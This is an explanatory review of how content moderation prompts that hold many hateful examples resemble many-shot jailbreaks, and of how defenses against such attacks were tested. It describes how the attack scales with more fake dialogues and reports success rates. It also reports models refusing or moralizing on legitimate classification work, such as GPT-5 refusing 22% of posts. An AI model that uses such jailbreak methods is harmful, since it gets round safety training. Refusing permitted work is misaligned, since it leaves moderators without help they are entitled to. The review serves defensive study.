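# Legitimate work that puts many harmful examples in a language model's context

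## Why an honest prompt can look like an attack

People who work with harmful material use large language models in many ways. Content moderators paste in abusive posts and ask which rule each post breaks. Engineers collect slurs and threats to train automatic detectors, researchers sort extremist propaganda by theme, and novelists want help with a murder scene. The text they give the model, called a prompt, can contain hundreds of harmful passages. Prompts from people trying to break a model's safety rules can too, so a defense that reacts to the passages themselves will stop both groups.

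### What the model receives

A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start of 2023, a window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The windows of late 2026 are about 250 times larger. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists 1,050,000 tokens for that OpenAI model, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and an EconoTimes report on NEAR AI's model catalog (2026) lists one million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two hundred social media posts of fifty tokens each come to 10,000 tokens, which is more than double the whole window of early 2023 and about one percent of the input GPT-6.2 Astra accepts.

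All this room makes it practical to teach a model by example. A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example in the prompt, usually an input paired with an output. After enough pairs of English words and their French translations, a model will translate the next English word without being retrained or told to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested it with rows of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by a matching row of the words "evens" and "odds". They gave no instructions, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. In their early trials it did better with more examples, up to a point. Examples are useful to a moderator because a written policy leaves many cases unsettled, and 200 decided cases show how the policy is applied in practice.

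Chat models also receive role tags, which mark text as coming from the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user or the assistant (the model itself). As Ackerman and Panickssery explain, the model learns in training to treat system text as authoritative. Assistant text is mostly the model's own output, which training shapes to be helpful and to stay within limits. User text comes from outside and may contain rude words, errors and harmful requests. A hateful post is therefore normal in a user message, but it is what training is meant to prevent in an assistant message.

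Safety training teaches a model not to help with harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train models to comply with prompts classed as safe and refuse those classed as unsafe. Whether a model trained this way refuses can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding question that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training that grades the model's answer instead. The reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both scored from 0 to 1, so an unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is.

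In theory, the newer method should suit the moderator, who wants a short, harmless label. But OpenAI sorted the prompts in its experiments by the user's apparent intent (benign, dual-use or malicious), so the results don't establish whether a model will do a harmless task surrounded by a lot of harmful text.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to overcome safety training. The attacker fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then ends it with another harmful question. The model will probably still refuse after a handful of dialogues, but after a very large number (Anthropic tried up to 256) it tends to continue the pattern and answer. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that this effect grows predictably with the number of dialogues.

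The attack relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Anthropic describes it as a special case of in-context learning, and performance on harmless tasks improves along the same kind of curve as examples are added. A developer who weakened the model's response to long runs of examples would also make the moderator's 200 decided cases less effective. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify a prompt before it reaches the model. A separate classifier that screens prompts, called an input filter, has little information besides the prompt.

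### The same 200 posts, twice

Suppose someone has collected 200 hateful posts and builds two prompts out of them.

In the labeling prompt, the system message holds a hate-speech policy with five numbered rules. The user message lists 200 posts, each with the number of the rule it breaks, and ends with a 201st post whose number is left blank. This layout is close to ordinary practice. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that applies moderation policies, puts the policy in the system message and the content to classify in the user message.

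The imitation prompt contains no policy. A user message asks for a comment on a news story, and the assistant's reply is the first hateful post. The other 199 posts follow in the same way, each as the assistant's reply to a new request. Then the user asks for one more comment.

Every hateful word in one prompt is also in the other. A filter that scored the text for slurs and threats would give the two nearly the same score, since 200 rule numbers would barely change it. Both prompts are also long, repeat a single pattern 200 times and break off where the pattern calls for another item.

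The two prompts differ first in where the posts appear in each demonstration. In the labeling prompt, the posts are inputs and the rule numbers are outputs, while in the imitation prompt the posts are the outputs. In-context learning continues the pattern of the outputs, so 200 demonstrations make the model more likely to give the correct rule number, a digit from 1 to 5, in the first case and more likely to write a new hateful post in the second.

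This is close to what philosophers of language call the use-mention distinction, which *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces back to Tarski and Quine. A speaker uses the word "bananas" to say that bananas have a peel, and mentions it to say that it has seven letters. The labeling prompt mentions the posts, while in the imitation prompt the assistant appears to use them in its own voice. In the 2024 study, GPT-4, now a very old model, mistook mention for use in 20% of replies that people had written to rebut hate speech. Informal replies like these often lack the quotation marks that would flag a mention.

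Placement is also a less reliable signal than the two prompts suggest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lets developers send any sequence of messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. An honest engineer may put each post in a user message and each rule number in an assistant message, which produces the same alternating pattern as a many-shot attack. An attacker can instead paste a whole invented dialogue into one user message. Input sanitization strips the real role tags from submitted text, but Ackerman and Panickssery also tested attacks that used made-up tags instead.

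The *Model Spec* gives quoted text no authority, so if one of the 200 posts in the labeling prompt contains a command, the model should treat the command as material to label. This wording comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

### Harmful content and harmful tasks

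Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, put the difference between the two prompts into notation. They were studying detoxification, the job of rewriting a hateful text so that it keeps its meaning and loses the abuse. An input x has two parts, an instruction and a piece of content, and two functions describe it:

- t(x) = 1 if the content is toxic, and 0 if it is not.
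- g(x) = 1 if the instruction is inadmissible, for example because it endorses hate or incites harm, and 0 if the instruction is acceptable.

Im and colleagues call g an admissibility function, although a value of 1 means *inadmissible*. The variable t represents content harm, and g represents task harm.

Now let M(x) be the model's output and let r equal 1 when that output is a refusal. The false refusals are the set

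F = {x : g(x) = 0 and r(M(x)) = 1}

and the correct refusals are

C = {x : g(x) = 1 and r(M(x)) = 1}.

Neither definition uses t, so toxic content, however extreme, cannot by itself make a refusal correct. Both of the 200-post prompts have t = 1, but a refusal is false for the labeling prompt, which has g = 0, and correct for the imitation prompt, which has g = 1. A prompt can also have g = 1 and t = 0. For example, a polite one-line request for a hateful post about some group may contain no toxic text, and a model should still refuse it. An attack has worked when g(x) = 1 and the model complies.

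Im and colleagues tested only one of these combinations. They kept only toxic texts and gave every model the same short rewriting instruction, so t was 1 and g was 0 throughout. The refusal rates they report, from about 3% to 32% across nine models, are therefore rates of false refusal. They did not test whether a model that refused less would also have accepted more inadmissible requests.

### Refusing, moralizing and misjudging

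Suppose the 201st post in the labeling prompt quotes abuse its author received, and none of the five rules forbids this. The right answer is that the post breaks no rule. A model can get this wrong in three ways. Some studies count these separately and others combine them, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

The model may simply refuse the task. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o mini was asked to rewrite toxic sentences and sometimes replied with only a one-line apology. A block by an input filter looks much the same to a moderator, even though the model never answered.

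The model may also give the right label but add a paragraph on the harms of hate speech. Im and colleagues call this partial refusal and count it as a refusal in their totals. In these cases r is 0, but another function, s, which marks unneeded safety warnings or moralizing, is 1. A person can skip the extra text, but software that expects a single digit may fail on it.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses "partial refusal" more loosely, to include answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, answers that misread the question, and claims not to know a fictional character's passport number. One of its twelve prompt types is a harmless instruction wrapped around a harmful sentence, such as a request to translate "How to make a bomb" into Spanish. Each of the four models tested fully or partly refused at most two of the 35 prompts of this type. This is some reason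 to doubt that harmful words alone explain the higher refusal rates elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about how models respond to 200 hateful posts in a row.

The remaining failure is over-flagging, where the model does the task but gets the answer wrong, here by labeling the victim's post as hate speech. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measures it by counting comments that people judged benign but a model labeled toxic. Counting refusals won't detect it, since r and s are both 0, so the model's label has to be compared with a human's.

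Surface wording can have a large effect on how current models classify text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The model labeled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labeled it non-toxic when "they" replaced "you".

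Counting one kind of failure can also hide another. For a smaller sample, Yue and Vance excluded 198 threads in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered at least one comment without choosing any of the options. Whatever the reason for those non-answers, the comments in the excluded threads were slightly more toxic than the rest (9% against 7.5%).

### What the honest work produces

The labeling prompt is the easy case, because the model answers with a rule number, which contains none of the harm in the posts. An analysis of how the same posts portray their targets will probably quote some of them. When the task is rewriting, the amount of harm in the output depends on the kind of rewrite, since detoxification removes the abuse and a faithful translation keeps all of it.

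*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that between 32% and 51% of responses counted as harmful in translation, polishing and summarization, its three tasks that depend most on the supplied text. Almost all of the harm came from the user's own text. Under this scoring, an accurate translation of a hateful post is a failure, even though it is what the translator asked for.

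One possible test is whether the model adds anything to the harmful content it is given. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes similar instructions, such as to analyze harmful content "without extending it into operational harmful guidance". Labels, analyses and most rewrites can pass this test.

Some honest work cannot pass it, because the work's purpose is to produce new harmful text. A novelist may need the next page of a villain's speech. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a security company that wants phishing emails, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, to train a classifier that will protect its customers. A scammer who wants the same emails could send an identical prompt, and since g depends only on the prompt, it would have the same value for both. The two requests differ in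 who is asking and where the emails will go, but x need not include either fact.

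## Defenses against many-shot jailbreaking and what they were tested on

Developers can defend against many-shot jailbreaking by retraining the model, cleaning up the prompt or adding text to it. Each approach works to some degree against attacks. Their effect on the labeling prompt is less clear, because researchers tested them mostly on attacks and ordinary harmless requests.

### The power law and the first defenses

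In its 2024 study, Anthropic tracked how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers used the negative logarithm of that probability, which is zero when the answer is certain and rises as the answer becomes less likely. Its average followed a power law:

E[−log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C n^(−α) + K

Here C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α is how quickly demonstrations reduce that resistance, and K is a floor. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

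A defense can raise C or lower α, and lowering α helps much more. If K is zero and α is 0.5, doubling C forces the attacker to use four times as many demonstrations for the same effect, say 400 instead of 100. That is a real obstacle in a small context window, but in a large one the attacker can add more demonstrations. If α fell to zero, extra demonstrations would stop helping the attacker, however long the context.

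Anthropic's training methods raised C, which made the model harder to attack with a short prompt, but left α almost unchanged, so each added demonstration still helped the attacker about as much as before. This was true of both ordinary safety training and training aimed at the attack itself, in which the model saw attacks of up to ten demonstrations followed by a harmless answer.

The targeted training also had a side effect that could matter to a moderator. After enough of it, adding harmless question-and-answer pairs to a prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had already learned what those answers look like, so it had nothing left to learn from the examples. That would be no loss, but the result would be the same if the model had stopped learning from examples altogether, and this experiment doesn't show which happened.

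Some changes to the prompt worked better. Anthropic first put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, in front of the attack. Against requests involving deception, this reduced the success rate of a 205-demonstration attack only from 61% to 54%. Then the researchers placed a warning before and after the attack, and the rate fell to 2%. In the opening warning, they told Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and to "feel free to refuse to answer if the question goes against your principles". The researchers left the downsides for honest users to future work, and Anthropic was still studying them when it announced the results in April 2024.

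### Training a model to break the pattern

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery got better results from training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. Their training set had about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks with a new final reply. In some, an assistant answers 8 to 49 harmful questions and then refuses the last one. In others, the assistant insults the user 8 to 65 times in reply to innocent questions and then gives a polite answer. The rest of the set was ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve in-context learning.

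They combined this fine-tuning with input sanitization, which they simulated by swapping the real role tags for made-up ones. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the share of replies judged appropriate, with a range where the judges differed. Each attack had 48 demonstrations, except in the third set, which had room for only 28.

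| Attack | No defense | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Sanitization alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked so well partly because a small model can't interpret unfamiliar tags. If so, it would help a larger model less, which fits Anthropic's finding that, for a larger model, changing the tags moved the intercept of the power law but not its slope.

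Fine-tuning changed the slope, which Anthropic's training had failed to do, and often flattened it completely. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the training examples that used made-up tags, because without them the model didn't generalize beyond its training set. Some slope remained on the first set of harmful questions, where they projected that the jailbreak would work on the fine-tuned model at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They took this to be four times the model's context limit, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, give the limit for Llama 3.1 as 128,000 tokens. The projected failure point is therefore well within the model's context window, but the study didn't test prompts of that length.

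A failed experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery also bears on the moderator's problem. They tried to adjust the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, so that it could better tell its own words from the user's. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal in-context learning as well. This is some evidence that following a harmful pattern and following an honest one depend on much the same mechanisms, although it comes from one small model and one family of methods.

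### The harmless tests

A model that refused everything would pass most of these attack tests, so Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether their training had harmed the model's other abilities. They tested in-context learning with the parity task, which uses rows of ones and zeros. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. But the training set had included number-sequence puzzles in the same format, with all the examples in the user's message, so the model had already been trained on something close to the parity task.

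To check for false refusals, the researchers used 200 prompts that only sound harmful and 200 that are harmful, all from the public test set *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). To build the set, Cui, Chiang and colleagues had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and then rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe to keep. The set's roughly 1,000 "hard" prompts are ones that several leading models refused anyway, such as a request for legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered.

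Cui and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.0% of the hard prompts, so it had plenty of room to improve. In Ackerman and Panickssery's sample, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of them than the original and was no worse at refusing the harmful prompts. This is good evidence that the training didn't make the model generally more likely to refuse prompts just because they contain alarming words.

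It is weaker evidence about moderation, because an OR-Bench prompt is a short question that looks suspicious but is fine, with no other text supplied. In the labeling prompt, the request is obviously fine but the supplied text is obviously harmful. A model could get better at the first kind of case without getting better at the second.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) comes closer, using the same Llama model. It tests harmless tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on harmful sentences and counts a refusal as an error, but its example prompts each contain only one such sentence. Yuan and colleagues ran a longer test in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, with 20 prompts per scenario, and the models refused more as the turns went by. The context was up to four of the model's own earlier replies. They think refusals rose because those replies had drifted from what was expected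 in the scenario, which is a different problem from having 200 hateful posts in the context.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the models on ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, the fine-tuned model scored 7.73 and the original 7.85, which is well within the margin of error. In long harmless chats, judges who saw both models' replies side by side preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, so this preference may mostly reflect style. When the judges rated replies one at a time, they found no significant difference.

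Those one-at-a-time ratings, which also produced the attack results, may miss needless refusals. The judges were told to check only whether a reply "goes against typical LLM safety post-training", and a needless refusal doesn't obviously do that. In the insult attacks, the last question was innocent and the right response was to answer it, but a model that refused could still have passed.

The next table sets these tests beside the labeling prompt.

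| Prompt | Many examples? | Harmful text? | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity task | Yes | No | Follow the examples |
| OR-Bench hard prompts | No | Only harmful-sounding | Answer |
| MT-Bench | No | No | Answer |
| Long harmless chats | Earlier turns only | No | Answer |
| Harmful-question attacks | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Insult attacks | Yes | Yes | Answer, ignoring the examples |
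| Labeling prompt (untested) | Yes | Yes | Follow the examples |

None of the tests required the model to learn a legitimate task from harmful examples. Whenever a prompt contained many harmful examples, the correct response was to ignore them. The insult attacks most resemble legitimate work because they end with a harmless question, but even there the model had to disregard the behavior shown in the examples.

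The training data has the same gap. Half of the attack examples put the whole dialogue inside the user's message, as someone would when pasting in a transcript for analysis. The number puzzles put their examples there too. So the model saw harmless examples that it should follow and harmful ones that it should not. It could have handled both by learning the intended lesson, not to copy an assistant that misbehaves, or by learning a cruder rule, to stop following examples once they contain harmful text.

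Both rules give the right answer on all the training examples and on every test in the table except the last, so the results don't show which rule the model learned. If it learned the cruder rule, it might refuse an honest transcript, which would make it useless as a judge of red-team attacks. This is an inference from how the training set was built, and nobody has shown that it happens.

### A refusal at the end of the prompt

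*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEnd, a method that adds the same exchange after every user request and leaves the model unchanged. In this exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines.

The idea comes from an account of why the attack works. Chen and colleagues took one harmful request and looked at how two small models represented it internally. After one harmful demonstration, the representation was among those of other harmful requests, which the models refuse. As the number of demonstrations rose to 16, it moved steadily over to the harmless side. They argue that the demonstrations act like a brief round of fine-tuning on harmful data. To a first approximation, N demonstrations shift the representation Z of a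 request x by

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L(qᵢ, aᵢ)

where qᵢ and aᵢ are the question and answer in demonstration i, L measures how unexpected the model finds that answer, and η is a step size. Each demonstration pushes the model toward giving answers like its own. Because the formula divides by N, it describes an average push, and it doesn't by itself explain why more demonstrations have a larger effect. The evidence for that is the measured drift.

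If harmful demonstrations push one way, a refusal should push the other way:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

How well a refusal in the prompt defends against many-shot jailbreaking depends heavily on its position. Without a defense, many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 63.5% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 58.0% with one refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2% with it at the end. Anthropic had found that even 20 refusals did little, but it had put them at the start of the prompt.

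SafeEnd also reduced the success rate from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues label these as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama's peak, at 64 demonstrations, and 39.5% as Qwen's highest rate in tests with up to 256. The percentages are therefore more reliable than the stated number of demonstrations.

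Even without added defenses, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro look considerably harder to attack this way than Claude 2.0 was. In 2024, Anthropic's plain attack with 128 demonstrations succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of HarmBench requests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also old models by late 2026, and a figure for one kind of request may not hold for another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories, because companies put much more work into guarding against biological misuse.

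Chen and colleagues checked for false refusals with two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and OKTest. With SafeEnd, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. A rival defense that retrains the model raised Llama's rates to 28.0% and 17.0%. SafeEnd also lowered scores only slightly on seven tests of general ability, including two that used long documents, where Llama's scores fell by less than half a point.

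SafeEnd did well on long harmless prompts and on harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but none of these prompts combined a long input with a lot of harmful text. The short prompts are also getting easy for models. XSTest has 250 handwritten questions, including one about Harry Potter's criminal history, and Cui and colleagues considered it too simple for the leading models of 2024. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on several older false-refusal benchmarks, including OR-Bench, and found that the models hardly ever failed. Developers of new defenses still use these sets. *TERM*, published in November 2026, takes its examples of harmless requests from XSTest and OKTest.

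### What each defense might do to the labeling prompt

None of these studies tested anything like the labeling prompt, so each defense's effect on it has to be inferred from how the defense works. One version of the prompt puts all the posts in a single user message.

Refusal training might not affect this prompt. The outputs in its demonstrations are digits, which shouldn't trigger a refusal in a model that has learned not to copy a misbehaving assistant. A model that learned the cruder rule might refuse, or it might ignore the 200 decided cases and label the last post from the written policy alone. The insult examples reward similar behavior, since the model has to answer the final question without following the pattern. Ignoring the cases would be harder to spot than a refusal, because the moderator would still get a valid rule number, but the model would do worse on the borderline posts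 that the examples were there to settle. To detect this, a researcher would have to check whether accuracy still rises as the number of examples grows.

Sanitization should have no effect here, because the message contains no role tags. It would matter more for a chat transcript pasted in with its original tags. Removing the tags may make it unclear which lines came from the assistant, and without that information, a model can't judge whether the assistant misbehaved.

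Anthropic's warning text leaves all 200 posts in place, and its wording allows for harmless requests. Taken literally, it gives a model no reason to refuse to supply a rule number. But general safety instructions can have a broader effect than their wording suggests. When Cui and colleagues told models in the system message to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large did better, with increases of around 20% and 10%. The increase in harmless requests refused because of a warning therefore depends heavily on the model, and someone would have to measure it on each one. The second half of the warning also comes between the 201st post and its missing number, so the model might reply to the warning instead of giving the number.

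A more aggressive rewrite of the prompt would delete or soften the harmful passages. For moderation this defeats the purpose, because the model has to classify those passages.

Input filters are probably the greatest risk to the labeling prompt. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that they stopped plain many-shot attacks completely, because such prompts openly contain harmful text, as the labeling prompt does. Kim and colleagues found that harmful content in the examples is not the main cause of safety failures in long prompts, so a filter that looks for such content could miss some attacks and still block honest work. Checking the output seems more promising, since the answer is a harmless rule number. However, the output guards that *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes screen the prompt and the answer together, so the 200 posts could still trigger them.

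SafeEnd's effect is the hardest to predict. In an attack, its refusal offsets demonstrations that push the model toward harmful answers. The labeling prompt's demonstrations end in digits, so they should produce much less of that push, and the added refusal might tip the model into refusing. The results on XSTest and OKTest are evidence against this, since those prompts also lack demonstrations of harmful answers and refusals rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But those prompts contain very little harmful text, while 200 hateful posts may bring the model close to refusing even without SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added exchange may interact with an application's formatting or system message, and a moderation tool depends on both. Running the same posts through the labeling prompt and the imitation prompt, with and without SafeEnd, would test its effect.

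## Content moderation with labeled examples

Several studies have measured how models respond to prompts like the labeling prompt when no extra defense is in place. Most report accuracy but little about refusals.

### Policy, examples, post

A real moderation prompt can be much shorter than the labeling prompt. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of notes on OpenAI's moderation model of that name, gives a template that states the task, defines key terms, lists what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and includes four to six short examples labeled 1 (violation) or 0 (safe). The template ends with the post to classify and a request for a 1 or a 0.

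The most useful safe examples are near misses, which look like violations but aren't, such as a post that quotes abuse its author received. If every safe example were a post about gardening, a model could match all the labels by flagging any post that contains a slur.

A prompt is also easier to change than an older moderation system. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains, a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labeled posts, so adding a rule means retraining the classifier. With a language model, the moderator can rewrite the policy and swap a few examples in an afternoon.

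A written policy may not be enough by itself. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger safeguard model scored 46.3% on a test of applying several policies at once, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%.

### What the examples add

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tested how well three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) detected toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews when given between 0 and 192 labeled examples. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were correctly flagged with the share of harmful posts caught.

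On toxic comments alone, Llama reached 0.971 with 128 examples, half of them toxic. BERT, an older model that the researchers trained on 4,000 labeled comments, scored 0.969. More examples didn't always help. When examples were chosen at random, Mistral and Qwen both did best with only eight, scoring 0.957.

To simulate a new rule, Zhang and colleagues removed the toxic comments from Llama's examples, leaving spam and film reviews, and then tested Llama on toxic comments. With enough of the remaining examples, Llama still blocked more than 98% of the toxic comments. This is an easy test of adapting to a new rule, because a language model already associates toxic comments with harm.

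Some forums tolerate rough language and need the model to allow comments it would normally flag, so the researchers relabeled some toxic comments as benign. One or two of these changed Llama's answers when the prompt contained few other examples, but they lost their effect as the number of ordinary examples grew. Adding a written definition of toxicity as benign helped. When the prompt contained this definition, eight relabeled comments and 128 other examples, Llama allowed about 99% of toxic comments without losing accuracy on spam and film reviews. A moderator with an unusual rule should probably state it in the prompt as well as give labeled examples.

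For borderline cases, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (*Learning from Disagreement*, 2025) chose examples by how much human annotators had disagreed about them. They tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five English datasets of sexist, hateful or offensive posts. Each prompt had either no examples or ten toxic and ten non-toxic ones. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts, so a model can't score well by calling every post harmless.

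Including examples mattered much more than choosing them carefully. The average rose from 0.572 without examples to between 0.667 and 0.683 with them. Examples with moderate disagreement gave the best result, but random ones reached 0.673 to 0.675.

Part of the gain came from the examples showing Qwen2.5-72B the required answer format rather than teaching it the rule. Without examples, the model failed to give a usable answer for 3,375 of the 4,000 posts in the sexism dataset, and the researchers scored all of these as "not toxic". With that model left out, the average still rises from 0.591 to 0.680 with the best set of examples, so the format problem explains only a small part of the improvement.

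Adding examples did not always help. Llama-3-70B scored 0.666 without examples on posts from the social network Gab and between 0.607 and 0.670 with them. On three of the five datasets, HateBERT, a small model trained for the task, beat every prompted model. A moderator who has thousands of labeled posts and a stable rule may not need a large prompt.

Labels may also help a model less when the posts are messy. Zhang and colleagues labeled 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon and tested Llama on them with 48 examples of different kinds.

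| Examples in the prompt | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public datasets | 88.3% | 20.3% | 0.795 |
| From Mastodon | 83.6% | 22.4% | 0.770 |
| From Mastodon, with reasons | 80.0% | 1.9% | 0.875 |

Examples from the same network made the results slightly worse until each one came with a reason for its label. With the reasons added, false flags dropped sharply, but Llama missed a few more harmful posts. A moderator would probably accept that tradeoff, since most posts on a real platform are harmless. It isn't clear that the reasons in the examples caused the improvement, because the new format also made Llama write its own reason before each label, which could have improved its judgment.

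### Do the examples cause refusals?

Zhang and colleagues could not have observed a refusal, because their software restricted the model to the permitted labels. A model that would otherwise have refused still had to output one of them. Anyone who runs an open model can apply the same restriction. The study has no data on whether the forced labels are accurate for posts the model would have refused to label.

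Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal wording. Only Llama-3-8B refused more than a few posts. Without examples, it refused 151 of the 4,000 posts in the sexism dataset (3.8%) and 247 of the 4,691 in one of the offensive-language datasets (5.3%). With 20 examples, it refused none, regardless of which examples the researchers chose or how they ordered them.

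Adding ten toxic posts to the prompt made this model less likely to refuse, perhaps because the labels made it obvious that the answer was a single digit. The result is encouraging for the labeling prompt, but it comes from one small, old model, and ten toxic posts are far fewer than 200. The researchers had also told the model in the system message that it was an expert in content moderation, to discourage refusals.

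### GPT-5 as a classifier and as a judge

GPT-5 refused far more often in a test with no examples in the prompt. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,178 social media posts, each a picture with a short text. In a single prompt, they told the model that it was an expert safety classifier, defined hate speech and asked for a category. GPT-5 refused to classify 261 posts (22.16%), while none of the other eight models refused more than four.

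All 261 were false refusals, because the task was acceptable whatever the post contained and OpenAI's rules let its models classify harmful user-supplied text. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that GPT-5's newer safety training, which grades the answer instead of the prompt, should suit moderators, since the older GPT-4o did not refuse any requests.

Sun and colleagues then tried a procedure modeled on a trial:

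1. A model playing the prosecutor scans the post for open signs of hate.
2. If it finds any, it presents its case, and a model playing the defender replies once.
3. If it finds none, it looks for implied hate. When that search also fails, the post is passed as harmless. Otherwise the two sides argue for up to three rounds.
4. A model playing the judge reads the post and the arguments and gives the verdict.

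GPT-5 was only the judge. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model from Alibaba, played both of the other roles. GPT-5's refusals fell to 77, or 6.54%.

The researchers labeled each text and picture both separately and together, so readers can see what GPT-5 refused. The totals leave out six posts that Qwen's service rejected.

| Text alone | Picture alone | Together | Posts | Refused as classifier | Refused as judge |
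|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | 66 | 44 | 8 |
| Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 192 | 79 | 34 |
| Hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful | 119 | 46 | 4 |
| Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | 99 | 34 | 13 |
| Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | 126 | 35 | 3 |
| Not hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | 169 | 18 | 12 |
| Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful | 361 | 1 | 1 |

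Openly hateful posts had the most refusals, 79. Moderators most need a second opinion on posts whose text and picture are each hateful alone but harmless together, as in some satire, and these posts had the highest refusal rate, two in three.

GPT-5 refused 41% of the posts with hateful text, compared with 11% of those with a hateful picture and harmless text. Sun and colleagues attribute many of the refusals to surface keywords, but GPT-5 must also have detected implied messages, because it refused about a third of the posts whose hateful meaning appears only when text and picture are combined.

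### Recasting or extra processing?

Sun and colleagues argue that the trial changes the task from generating text to weighing evidence, and that the defender gives the judge a safe reason to proceed. But the task in the original prompt was already classification. The trial changed GPT-5's role and added another model's analysis of the post to the prompt, and either change could have reduced the refusals.

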